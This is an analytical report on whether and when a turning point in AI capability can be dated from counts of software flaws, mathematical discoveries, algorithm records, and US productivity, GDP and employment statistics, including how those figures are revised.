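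METR presents this as a possible explanation in an unfinished note, which has had less review than its reports. The explanation holds only if gains from longer reasoning happened to slow at about the time gains from pretraining picked up. A fairly easy way to check it would be to limit every OpenAI model to the same short answer length, with no room to reason first. If the explanation is right, this test should show little progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and a clear acceleration in early 2026.

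## Do counts of discoveries show a turning point?

If AI can do original work, people should find software flaws, proofs and faster algorithms more often, and a long-running count of such discoveries should change slope. These counts have an advantage over benchmarks because no developer can train a model on an answer that nobody knows yet. They also include discoveries that people made with AI's help but never credited to AI.

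In August 2026, METR gathered about twenty public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. It marked January 2026 on its charts as a date from which AI's effects might be visible. Testing a date fixed beforehand avoids the stricter statistical cut-offs needed when searching for the best date. But METR did not choose the date blind, because by August it was widely known that AI had been finding flaws all spring. METR also called its readings of the charts very loose. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR expected some mistakes to remain despite its checks.

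### Flaws in software

Counts of discoveries rose most clearly in security. The table compares all of 2025 with part of 2026 for four makers of widely used software. cURL transfers data over the internet, and OpenSSL encrypts it.

| Software | Flaws published in 2025 | Published in 2026 | Yearly pace relative to 2025 | 2026 flaws with some sign of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
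| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 confirmed, 9 possible |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

These increases are so large that they don't need a significance test. The US government's national database, which covers all kinds of software, had also matched its 2025 total by early August.

It is harder to say how much of the rise came from better AI. The credits are unreliable, since most of cURL's AI-marked flaws are credited to someone who works for an AI security company, with no explanation of how they found the flaw. Without the 27 confirmed and possible AI discoveries, OpenSSL still had 12 flaws in seven months, twice as many as in all of 2025. Some of those finders may have used AI without mentioning it, but more people were also looking. In April, Anthropic promised up to $100 million of model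 use for finding and fixing flaws, and other companies had similar programmes. The timing of the rise therefore partly reflects a surge in spending, although companies probably would not have spent so much on tools that found nothing.

METR found that the more severe categories generally grew less, but at cURL they grew more. Only two of the 2025 flaws there were rated above "low", compared with 14 by late June 2026, so the rise was not just in trivial bugs.

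The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited rose far less. The security company VulnCheck counted 10% more in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. This isn't strong evidence against a capability transition, because attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its publication. If defenders patch the new flaws quickly enough, the number exploited may never rise as much as the number published.

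None of these records dates the change well. Microsoft publishes its flaws in monthly batches, and their dates show when it fixed and disclosed them. Under the 90-day convention, a flaw found in November might first appear in February, so the published count can change three months after the pace of discovery does. Yearly totals are even worse, because the figures in the table would look much the same whether the pace had changed in December, February or April. It would be better to use the date when the finder reported each flaw to the maintainers.

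### Mathematics before September

METR judged that mathematics had probably sped up too, but on weaker evidence. The largest record is a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks the many problems Paul Erdős left unsolved. METR dated each solution by the year of the paper the site cites, and found that solutions became more frequent in 2024 and again in 2026, when many were credited at least partly to AI. Bloom warns against using the site to judge how fast mathematicians are solving the problems, because a solution can exist for decades before the site lists it.

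METR had no good explanation for the 2024 rise and did not know whether AI had helped with those papers, so the rise may not be related to the break in benchmark scores.

Lists of famous problems have firmer dates, but too few of them to show a turning point. David Hilbert's list of 1900 had twelve dated solutions, the last from 1998. The Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems had one. Ben Green's 100 open problems had 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. In the eight months between Green's revision of December 2025 and METR's study, the list gained two full solutions and one half solution. AI had a part in one of the full solutions and in the half solution. Counting the half solution as a full one makes three, and if solutions had kept arriving at random at the old rate, three or more would still appear in eight months about one time in eight.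 Green's list therefore gave little reason to think the rate had changed.

Papers are much easier to count than discoveries. Monthly combinatorics submissions to arXiv, the main server for mathematical preprints, averaged 368 in 2025, then rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. This is a clear break with a fairly clear date, but it shows that people were writing more papers, not necessarily that they were making more discoveries.

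Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, looked inside the papers for signs of more or better results. In a sample of about 70,000, the number of theorems per paper stayed flat. Established authors appeared on more papers each year, but only because they had more co-authors. When Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, their output barely changed. AI agents checked 4,800 proofs and, if anything, found more errors in those from 2025 than in earlier ones. Some were simple algebra mistakes, which suggests that many authors were not yet using AI to check their work.

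Most of Brand's data end in 2025, so they don't cover the 2026 surge in combinatorics. If the number of papers doubles while theorems per paper stay flat, the number of theorems also doubles. Neither count measures how much the theorems matter. Brand had an AI model rate their novelty and importance, and the ratings showed no improvement, but Brand did not trust an AI judge on that question.

### Seven records of better algorithms

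METR found no clear change in any of its seven series on algorithms:

- the time needed to train a small language model, in a public contest called nanoGPT
- the time needed to train an image classifier
- the smallest compressed size of a fixed sample of Wikipedia
- the speed of Gurobi, a commercial program for optimisation problems
- the best known solutions to a public library of such problems
- the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware
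- the theoretical cost of multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers)

Some of these series could have shown a turning point much better than others. The chess series is the most convincing. A tester plays every new build of Stockfish 20,000 times against the same older version, and the program has gained about 50 rating points a year with no sign of a faster pace. Gurobi has only one major release a year, and the latest in METR's series was from 2025, so that series could not have shown a break in January 2026.

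The nanoGPT contest is harder to interpret. Contestants made little progress from January to August 2025 and steady progress afterwards, and METR thought uncredited AI use might have contributed. The credited AI contributions were small. Two of them each saved about 1% of the training time, while an earlier optimisation method, Muon, had given a 21% speed-up.

The lack of acceleration puzzled METR because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system improved the best known results on all five optimisation problems they gave it. One possible explanation is that AI companies keep their best algorithms to themselves.

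### An autumn of proofs

METR published its study on 14 August. On 28 August, OpenAI began training the model that would make much of the study out of date, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

That model's first famous result was on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that solutions can develop a singularity, a point at which smooth motion breaks down. The events are unusually well documented, and Willison (2026) collected both sides' accounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using AI tools to work on related problems for almost a year when they had a breakthrough on 15 August. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved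 two Millennium problems and set its agents to work on all the open ones. The agents had a proof on 5 September. Checking it in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, took another 17 hours, and OpenAI published on 8 September.

The publication lag was three days. Even the latent date is fairly certain for this model, since it must fall within the eight days between the start of training and the proof. An older model might also have produced the proof if someone had spent enough on the attempt.

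The rumour matters for counting discoveries. Willison compares it to computer security, where hearing that a flaw exists can be enough for others to find it with AI. If one discovery sets off a search for the next, discoveries will cluster even when the models have not changed. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem, on 23 November, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day. Analysts would have to decide whether to count that as one discovery or two.

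The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. A count by release date would put all 372 problems on 6 October, even though OpenAI had said on 21 September that the model had already solved more than 100, and many of the manuscripts carry September dates. arXiv's submission figures do not include this release, the biggest of new mathematics that year, because OpenAI posted the manuscripts on GitHub.

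More effort explains these mathematical results less well than it explained the discoveries of software flaws. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, an average of about three hours of thinking. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one agent. People had spent far longer on many of these problems. The Navier–Stokes proof was an exception. Willison estimated that the tokens for the whole Millennium effort would have cost $15 million at public prices.

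OpenAI also revealed that it had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. After OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on 1 August, Willison (2026) objected in a post of the same title that the company had not said how many attempts had failed. A success rate is a better marker than a count, because running more attempts doesn't automatically raise it. Testing older models on the same 4,000 problems with the same computing budget would show fairly directly when the ability appeared.

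It is less clear whether the pace of discovery has changed permanently. The 4,000 problems had built up over decades, and once a new model has found the ones it can, a second pass by the same model would probably find fewer. The count could jump with each stronger model and flatten in between, so an analyst would need several jumps to estimate a slope.

Even lists on which solutions are rare show a change. The Millennium list had one solution in its first 26 years and then two in under eleven weeks, one of them on 20 November, when Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) puts the computer-checkable version at 17.4 million lines. At the old rate, the probability of two solutions in so short a time would be about one in 30,000. That figure slightly overstates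 the case against chance, since nobody chose the eleven weeks in advance, but chance is not a serious explanation. The Riemann hypothesis is also on Hilbert's list and a later one by Stephen Smale, so the three lists are not independent confirmations.

The date for mathematics still depends on the threshold. If the threshold is the first autonomous solution of a prominent open problem, AI crossed it in May, by OpenAI's account, when the company's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture appeared. If the threshold is solving such problems by the hundred, the model had crossed it by 21 September, when OpenAI announced this, though the company did not post the manuscripts until 6 October. METR's marker of January 2026 looks too early for either threshold.

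### Fast on paper

The October release also caused a sharp drop in one of METR's seven algorithm series. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω steps, and mathematicians have been lowering the best proven value of ω since the 1960s. The six improvements after 2010 lowered it from 2.3737 to 2.3713. OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25, a fall about fifty times as large as those six combined. On 24 November the company proved that no method can do better. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) found this proof even more surprising than the new value. Like a saturated benchmark, the series cannot improve any further, so it cannot date any later change.

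Two other results beat a limit that had stood since the 1960s. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, and the multiplication of very large whole numbers had both seemed to need about n log n steps. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the new methods raise the log n factor to the power 0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". For a trillion data points, that saves less than one step in a trillion. The November release went much further on the Fourier transform, reducing the count to roughly n times the square root of log n. At the same size, that would be about a sixth as many steps if the method had no overheads.

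*What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) calls most of the new algorithms "galactic", meaning that their overheads make them faster only for inputs far larger than anyone will ever have. Aaronson likewise knew of no direct practical use for the October results, though he expected the ideas behind them to lead to some.

METR's other six series track programs that people actually run, and a galactic algorithm will not make those faster. So the autumn's results don't change METR's finding on practical algorithms, for now. But METR's data end in August, before the model behind the October results existed, and include only public results. Aaronson is "virtually certain" that AI companies are holding back results relevant to the encryption in use today. There are good reasons to delay publishing such results, as with software flaws, but the public record will then date them by when a company chose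 to release them.

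## What can productivity and GDP statistics show, and how much are they revised?

Productivity statistics cover the stage when new technology lets people produce more per hour of work. This comes later than advances such as a proof or a galactic algorithm, which add nothing to national output. The statistics cover most of the private economy and go back to 1947, but AI has to spread through many firms before it affects the figures, and statisticians keep revising each figure for years.

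### How the figures are built

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates labour productivity by dividing real output (output adjusted for price changes) by hours worked. Its output measure covers about 76% of GDP. It excludes farms, general government, non-profit institutions and households, according to the technical notes in BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Excluding government makes sense because national accounts value much of its output at cost, so its measured productivity could hardly rise.

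BLS calculates hours worked by taking the hours that employers pay for, subtracting paid leave and adding off-the-clock work. For the self-employed, it uses a household survey. It does not count the time that AI agents spend working, so moving a task from staff to software raises output per hour if output stays the same.

Total factor productivity (TFP) also allows for capital, such as buildings, computers and software:

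TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share of income × growth in hours) − (capital's share × growth in capital)

Suppose output grows by 3% with no change in hours, while capital grows by 5% and earns 40% of income. Output per hour grows by 3% but TFP by only 1%, because the extra capital accounts for the other 2 points. TFP therefore better separates a more productive technology from a burst of investment. But it is a residual, so any error in measuring output, hours or capital ends up in it.

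BLS publishes output per hour every quarter but official TFP only once a year, usually in the following spring. Industry detail takes longer. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles GDP, produces growth accounts by industry jointly with BLS. The edition that runs through 2024 came out on 27 April 2026 (BEA, 2026), sixteen months after that year ended. At the same pace, the accounts that show whether the industries that use AI most sped up in 2026 will come out in spring 2028.

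### When each figure appears

| Release | Usual timing | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| First ("advance") GDP estimate | One month after the quarter | Projections fill gaps in the source data |
| First productivity figure | Five weeks after the quarter | Hours worked |
| Second GDP estimate | Two months | More complete monthly data |
| Revised productivity figure | About ten weeks | The new output figure |
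| Third GDP estimate | Three months | Further source data |
| Payroll benchmark | Early the next year | Corrected employment and hours |
| Annual update | September | Yearly surveys and tax records |
| Comprehensive update | About every five years | New definitions and methods |

The annual update matters most for dating because it revises several years of figures at once. According to BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates*, the 2026 update covered every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026. Even so, the best records it used were for 2023. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) lists business-survey and tax data for that year and explains that preliminary tax data for 2024 would not be ready. If the lag stays the same, tax data for 2026 will enter the GDP figures in September 2029.

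Comprehensive updates can alter the whole history of a series. The 1999 update added software to investment, and the 2013 update added research and development. The most recent was in 2023. A future update could similarly change what counts as AI investment, and so revise growth in years that analysts had thought settled.

In BEA's long-run record, the estimate of quarterly GDP growth typically moves up or down by about half a percentage point between the first and second estimates, and by more than a point between the first and the latest. The Philadelphia Fed keeps the old vintages of the data back to 1965.

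### The figures for 2025 and 2026

The table follows five recent quarters through the vintages. All are annualised growth rates.

| Quarter | GDP growth as published, in order | Productivity growth as published, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | not shown | 4.9%, 5.2%, now no more than 4.9% |
| Q4 2025 | 1.4%, 0.7%, 0.5% | 2.8%, 1.8% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.0%, 1.6%, 2.1%, 2.5% | 0.8%, 0.3% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.5% (second estimate), 2.2% | 1.4%, 2.1% |
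| Q3 2026 | 3.4%, 4.3% | 3.6%, 4.9% |

On 8 January 2026, BLS (2026) first estimated productivity growth for the third quarter of 2025 at 4.9%. A government shutdown had delayed the release by two months. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the jump to heavy business investment in AI. However, Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Morgan Stanley thought much of the rise was cyclical and its cause an open question.

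There was good reason for caution, because part of the jump in productivity was a rebound from the first half of 2025, when productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3%. The Productivity Institute (2026) attributed that weakness partly to companies that rushed in imports ahead of new tariffs. The GDP calculation subtracts imports, so it understates output when the other components do not fully record a surge in imports. Over the whole year to the third quarter, productivity grew by 1.9%, which is unremarkable.

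In March, BLS first estimated productivity growth for all of 2025, at 2.2%. The payroll benchmark had lowered the count of hours, which raised growth for 2024 from 2.8% to 3.0% and for the third quarter of 2025 to 5.2%. Less than three weeks later, BLS cut its estimate of fourth-quarter growth from 2.8% to 1.8%. Haver Analytics' *Productivity Growth* (2026) called the cut disappointing but described the new figure as comfortably within the recent range. The full-year figure fell only to 2.1%, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, a reprint of the BLS announcement.

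The cut came from output. For the fourth quarter, BEA (2026) had lowered GDP growth from 1.4% to 0.7% and then to 0.5%.

In May, The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) described a revival in productivity, which was 2.9% higher than a year earlier, although growth in the latest quarter was only 0.8%. By early June, that quarterly figure had been revised to 0.3%, as Quartz (2026) reported, because BEA (2026) had cut its estimate of first-quarter GDP growth from 2.0% to 1.6%. Later estimates more than reversed that cut, putting first-quarter GDP growth at 2.1% in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) and at 2.5% after the September update. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) also raised the estimate of second-quarter growth by 0.7 points.

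Newsroom America reported the first productivity growth figures for the next two quarters, 1.4% on 6 August and 3.6% on 5 November. Economists interviewed for Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) that week attributed the strong growth to solid output and a slow rise in hours worked. That nearly restates the definition of productivity, which is output per hour, and leaves open whether firms needed fewer workers because of AI or found it hard to hire.

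In the newest figures, dated 8 December, BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised third-quarter productivity growth to 4.9%, almost entirely because of an upward revision to output. That revision came from BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), which had larger figures for investment and consumer spending. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, notes that the productivity surge could explain why employers had added few jobs while GDP grew strongly. Economists still placed large gains from AI spending in the future.

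BLS described 4.9% as the fastest growth since the third quarter of 2020, so since March it must have revised down the 5.2% it had published for the third quarter of 2025. The current 2.4% growth rate for the past year implies that productivity grew at an average rate of about 1.3% over the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026. The first figures for those quarters averaged 1.8%, and the revised figures averaged about 1.1%.

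For the last four quarters in the table, the productivity figure moved by an average of 0.9 points between the first vintage and the last one shown, nearly as much as the 1-point AI effect in the earlier examples. Revisions change growth over a full year less, because the quarterly figures are annualised, which magnifies a change in one quarter about fourfold. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* put growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 at 2.1%, and the December revision raised it by 0.3 points.

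### Has productivity growth already changed?

Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Batten dates an acceleration to the beginning of 2023 and puts growth from then until the third quarter of 2025 at 2.7% a year. If that date is right, AI is unlikely to have started the acceleration, since ChatGPT had been out for only about a month by then.

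But the date is very uncertain. For a rise of 1.2 points, from 1.5% to 2.7%, with the same noise as in the earlier examples, the standard 95% interval would extend 14 years on either side of the estimated date. The choice of starting point also raises the average. Productivity fell by 1.5% in 2022, so some recovery was likely. In the March figures, growth averaged 2.4% from 2023 to 2025, but only 1.4% if 2022 is included.

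Productivity growth also varies by sector. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity fell at an annual rate of 0.5% in manufacturing and rose by 8.9% at corporations outside finance. Over four quarters the corporate series grew by 5.0%, up from 2.8% a year earlier, which looks much more like a break than the headline figures do. But the latest corporate figure is preliminary, and because BLS measures corporate output by the incomes it generates, errors in the first profit figures carry through to productivity.

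### The productivity J-curve

A new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from computers or AI, firms have to redesign jobs, retrain staff and reorganise their data. This work is an investment because its benefits last many years, but national accounts count the hours spent on it while mostly leaving out what it produces. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are building up these uncounted assets. Later, firms shift the hours back to ordinary production and the assets start to raise output, so measured productivity grows faster than actual productivity.

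In the example below, true productivity growth rises from 1.5% to 2.5% in year 1 and stays there. Hours worked are constant. The share of output that firms put into reorganisation grows and then shrinks.

| Year | Share of output that goes uncounted | True growth | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 1% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
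| 4 | 1% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 6 | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The official figures show no change for two years. A two-segment regression on the data through year 6 places the break at year 3, two years late, and estimates the new growth rate at 3%, half a point too high. If firms had moved the full 2% into reorganisation in year 1, measured growth would have dropped to about 0.5% that year, which is the dip that gives the J-curve its name.

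Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the hidden assets from the stock market. If investors value a company far above its recorded assets, and the excess rises with its spending on computers, some of the excess probably reflects reorganisation that the accounts missed. They estimated that counting the assets that go with computer hardware and software would have raised the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 by about 16%, a large effect for earlier technology. But share prices also reflect investors' hopes and companies' market power, which would be hard to separate from useful reorganisation in the middle of an AI boom.

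The J-curve also makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret, because slow growth could mean either that AI is having little effect or that firms are investing heavily in reorganising to use it. To tell which, analysts need to wait for later data or measure the reorganisation directly, for example by surveying how much staff time goes into it.

### Other things that blur the date

Data-centre spending raises GDP before AI makes other businesses more productive. A company that spends $100 million on a building and $100 million on imported servers adds $200 million to investment, but imports are subtracted from GDP, so GDP rises by about $100 million. Construction also adds to hours worked, so output per hour may change little at first. As the equipment comes into use, it raises capital per worker, and labour productivity can then grow faster with no change in total factor productivity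 (TFP). A break in GDP in 2025 or 2026 could therefore mark the start of an investment boom rather than a transition in AI capability.

A harder problem is that measured productivity depends on how statisticians treat prices. Suppose a firm used to pay $1,000 for a translation and now gets one of the same quality from an AI service for $20. If statisticians treat this as a 98% fall in the price of translation, real output is unchanged, and productivity rises because fewer people worked on it. If they treat the AI service as a different product, most of the output disappears from the accounts. In either case, a free chatbot that people use at home adds almost nothing to GDP beyond the advertising that pays for it.

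BEA changes its methods to keep up with the economy, and each change can alter measured growth by itself. In September 2026 it replaced the price index for consumer software with one that also covers game publishing and hosting services. In the same update, it changed its measure of how much investment advice households buy, which now follows payroll data for the advice industry. This second change was sensible, since the old price index for advice did not capture the quantity of services well. But if AI let half as many advisers serve the same clients equally well, the new method would show households buying about half as much advice, so AI could hardly raise measured productivity in investment advice.

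Adoption is also gradual and uneven. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. The survey runs every two weeks and its results appear within weeks, much faster than the productivity data. But the series also has a break in late 2025, when the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function instead of only in producing goods or services, and the reported share rose by well over half. An analyst who didn't know about the new question would have mistaken that rise for a transition. The survey also counts a firm that tried AI once in the two weeks the same as one that relies on it for most of its work.

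When adoption is slow, a sudden improvement in AI appears in productivity statistics as a gradual rise. If a capability arrived in a single month and gave each firm that adopted it a one-time 10% productivity gain, but took ten years to spread to half of the economy, it would add only about half a percentage point a year to national growth.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, looked for signs of a far larger change. In an economic singularity, growth keeps accelerating because computing and AI can replace scarce human labour. Whether this happens depends on how easily firms can substitute one for the other. If a fall in the price of computing leads firms to shift towards it more than proportionally, a growing share of income goes to capital. Since people can build capital much faster than they can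 add workers, output growth then accelerates without limit. If firms can't substitute that easily, the tasks that still need people limit overall growth.

Nordhaus turned this into tests that anyone can run on ordinary statistics. If a singularity were approaching, they should show the following:

- productivity growth that keeps rising, for example from 2% a year to 4% and then 8%
- a share of income going to capital that heads towards 100%
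- a growing amount of capital for each dollar of output
- prices of capital goods that fall faster and faster
- computers and software making up an ever larger part of all capital
- hourly pay that speeds up, even as labour's share of income shrinks
- consumers who spend more of their budget on information goods as these get cheaper

The prediction for pay follows from arithmetic. If output grew by 20% a year, labour's share fell by a tenth each year and hours worked stayed the same, pay would still rise by 8% a year.

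Nordhaus found that most of the tests failed. Capital's share of income and computing's share of capital were moving in the right direction, but so slowly that a singularity would still have been many decades away.

The December 2026 figures allow a rough update of three tests. Productivity fails, since its 2.4% growth over the past year is close to the average since 1947. Pay also fails, since real hourly compensation rose by only 0.7%. The income test is closer to being met, as labour's share fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, from 53.8% in the March figures for the end of 2025. Some of that drop may come from revisions, and high profits can have many causes. Even at a full point a year, labour's share would take more than fifty years to fall to zero. The falling share would be much stronger evidence if pay growth also accelerated, because few other explanations for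 the fall would predict that.

### How large an effect could be dated to within a year

With quarterly noise of 2.7 points, the 95% interval for the date of a break narrows to a year on either side only if growth suddenly rises by about 4.5 points, from 1.5% to 6% a year. Analysts would notice a change that large after about three quarters on average, plus the five weeks it takes for the first figure to come out.

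Revisions only modestly increase the rise needed. An analyst relying on first estimates, with errors like those of 2026, would need a rise of about 4.8 points. Correlation between quarters matters more, increasing the necessary rise to about 6 points with the 30% carry-over from the earlier example. Even then, the interval would cover only the break in measured productivity, which could come two years after the true break because of the J-curve.

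The same formula gives an interval of eighty years on each side for the gradual spread that adds half a point a year. Each side is slightly longer than the whole official series.

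## What can employment data show?

Employment figures come out sooner than productivity figures, and some are broken down by workers' age and occupation. US employers appear to have cut back hiring for office jobs since about the end of 2022, especially for people in their early twenties. It is much harder to tell whether AI started this, because several other things happened at about the same time.

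### Where the figures come from

BLS runs two monthly surveys and publishes both early in the following month. The household survey gives the unemployment rate and records age and occupation, but its figures for any one age within an occupation are very noisy because it reaches so few people in each group. The employer survey counts jobs by industry. It covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, according to American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026).

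The most complete source is the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW), which counts jobs from the tax records that nearly all employers file for unemployment insurance. The Economic Policy Institute's *Today's BLS preliminary benchmark revisions are necessary for timely and accurate data* (2025) explains that the QCEW is more accurate than the employer survey but slower.

| Source | Coverage | First figures | Age or occupation? |
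|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey | A sample of households | Early the next month | Both, but very noisy for small groups |
| Employer survey | A sample of employers | Early the next month | Neither |
| Survey of job openings and hires | A sample of employers | About five weeks after the month ends | Neither |
| Online job postings | Jobs advertised online | Within days | Occupation |
| ADP payroll records | Employers that use ADP, a payroll company | Within about two months | Both |
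| QCEW | Nearly all employers | About five months after the quarter ends | Neither |
| Yearly occupational estimates | A sample of employers | About a year later | Occupation |

Job postings are the fastest of these measures, but not every posting leads to a hire. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them. AI could therefore push postings up while hiring falls.

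Analysts can date a change in hiring more easily from the number of new hires than from headcount. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, and 200 people leave and 200 join each year. If it cuts hiring by a quarter, the number of new hires drops immediately, but headcount falls gradually, by about four people (0.4%) a month.

### The yearly benchmark revision

BLS revises each month's payroll figure over the next two months as late replies come in and it recalculates the seasonal adjustment. BLS's *Employment Situation Summary* (2026), for example, changed February's loss from 92,000 jobs to 133,000. A larger correction comes once a year, when BLS checks the employer survey against the tax records:

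1. BLS takes the survey's estimate of employment in March, before seasonal adjustment.
2. It takes the QCEW count for the same month and adds jobs that the tax records leave out, such as those on the railways.
3. It subtracts the survey's estimate from that count, industry by industry, and publishes the total in late summer as a preliminary revision. The official figures do not change yet.
4. The following February, it repeats the comparison with fuller records and corrects the March figure. It then spreads the correction evenly over the months back to the previous March and re-estimates the months since.

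| Month | Preliminary revision | Final revision |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | −911,000 (−0.6%) | −862,000 (−0.5%) |
| March 2026 | −79,000 (−0.1%) | Due in February 2027 |

The preliminary figures come from the 2025 and 2026 editions of BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)*. The 2026 edition puts the average revision over the past ten years at 0.2% in either direction, so the revision announced in the 2025 edition was unusually large. Reuters (2026) reported that when BLS published the final figure, it also cut its estimate of 2025 job growth from 584,000 to 181,000. This lowered average monthly growth from 49,000 jobs, which was already slow, to 15,000, which is close to stagnation.

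The benchmark makes the level of the series more accurate but can make the date of a change less clear. If firms stopped hiring abruptly in November 2025 and the survey missed it, BLS would spread the correction back to April. A small revision for the year can also hide larger shifts within it, since BLS re-estimates the seasonal pattern at the same time. Continuum Economics' *U.S. March 2026 Non-Farm Payroll Benchmark Revised Down by a Marginal 79k* (2026) forecasts lower job growth for the second and third quarters of 2025 and higher growth for the fourth. Corrections are also slow to arrive. An error that entered the survey in April 2025 will stay in the official series for 22 months, until February 2027.

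### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of an AI effect comes from ADP, whose clients employ over 26 million people in the US. Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the productivity J-curve, and his colleagues followed a fixed set of those clients, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They used ratings from earlier research to sort occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks were to language models.

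Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15% lower in the data to July 2025. Employers were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses, since total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

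The size of the effect depends on what the analyst controls for. In a sample of firms going back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the drop to 9 points. The control may be removing the effect of something else that hurt graduates, such as disrupted education during the pandemic. But AI may be best at replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's own effect.

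ADP's clients also don't represent the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services. Most of the difference came from education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs did better in the Census data.

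Private data get revised as well. A stricter analysis comparing occupations within the same firm showed a fall of about 11% for the most exposed group when the study first came out in August 2025. The same analysis, with newer data and better matching of job titles, shows a fall of about 5%, which is no longer statistically significant.

These data also probably do not point to November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured changes from that month because ChatGPT came out then, and did not search for a break date. In the longer sample, the most exposed jobs gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then lost about 13 by November 2022 and about 17 more afterwards. The loss was roughly 5 points a year in both periods, so on average the decline did not speed up when ChatGPT arrived. The researchers reasonably argue that a mere reversal of the pandemic boom should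 have stopped at the old level, but that argument is based on the size of the decline, not its timing.

The shortfall did not clearly grow faster when stronger models came out in late 2025 and early 2026. It grew by about 4 points in the eleven months to June 2026, compared with 15 points in the 32 months before.

### Why other studies found little

The Budget Lab at Yale looked for a much broader change by tracking the occupational mix over the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the lab found a largely stable labour market. The lab's measure, a dissimilarity index, is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the earlier mix. If clerks fell from 10% of the workforce to 8% and nurses rose from 5% to 7%, the index would be 2%.

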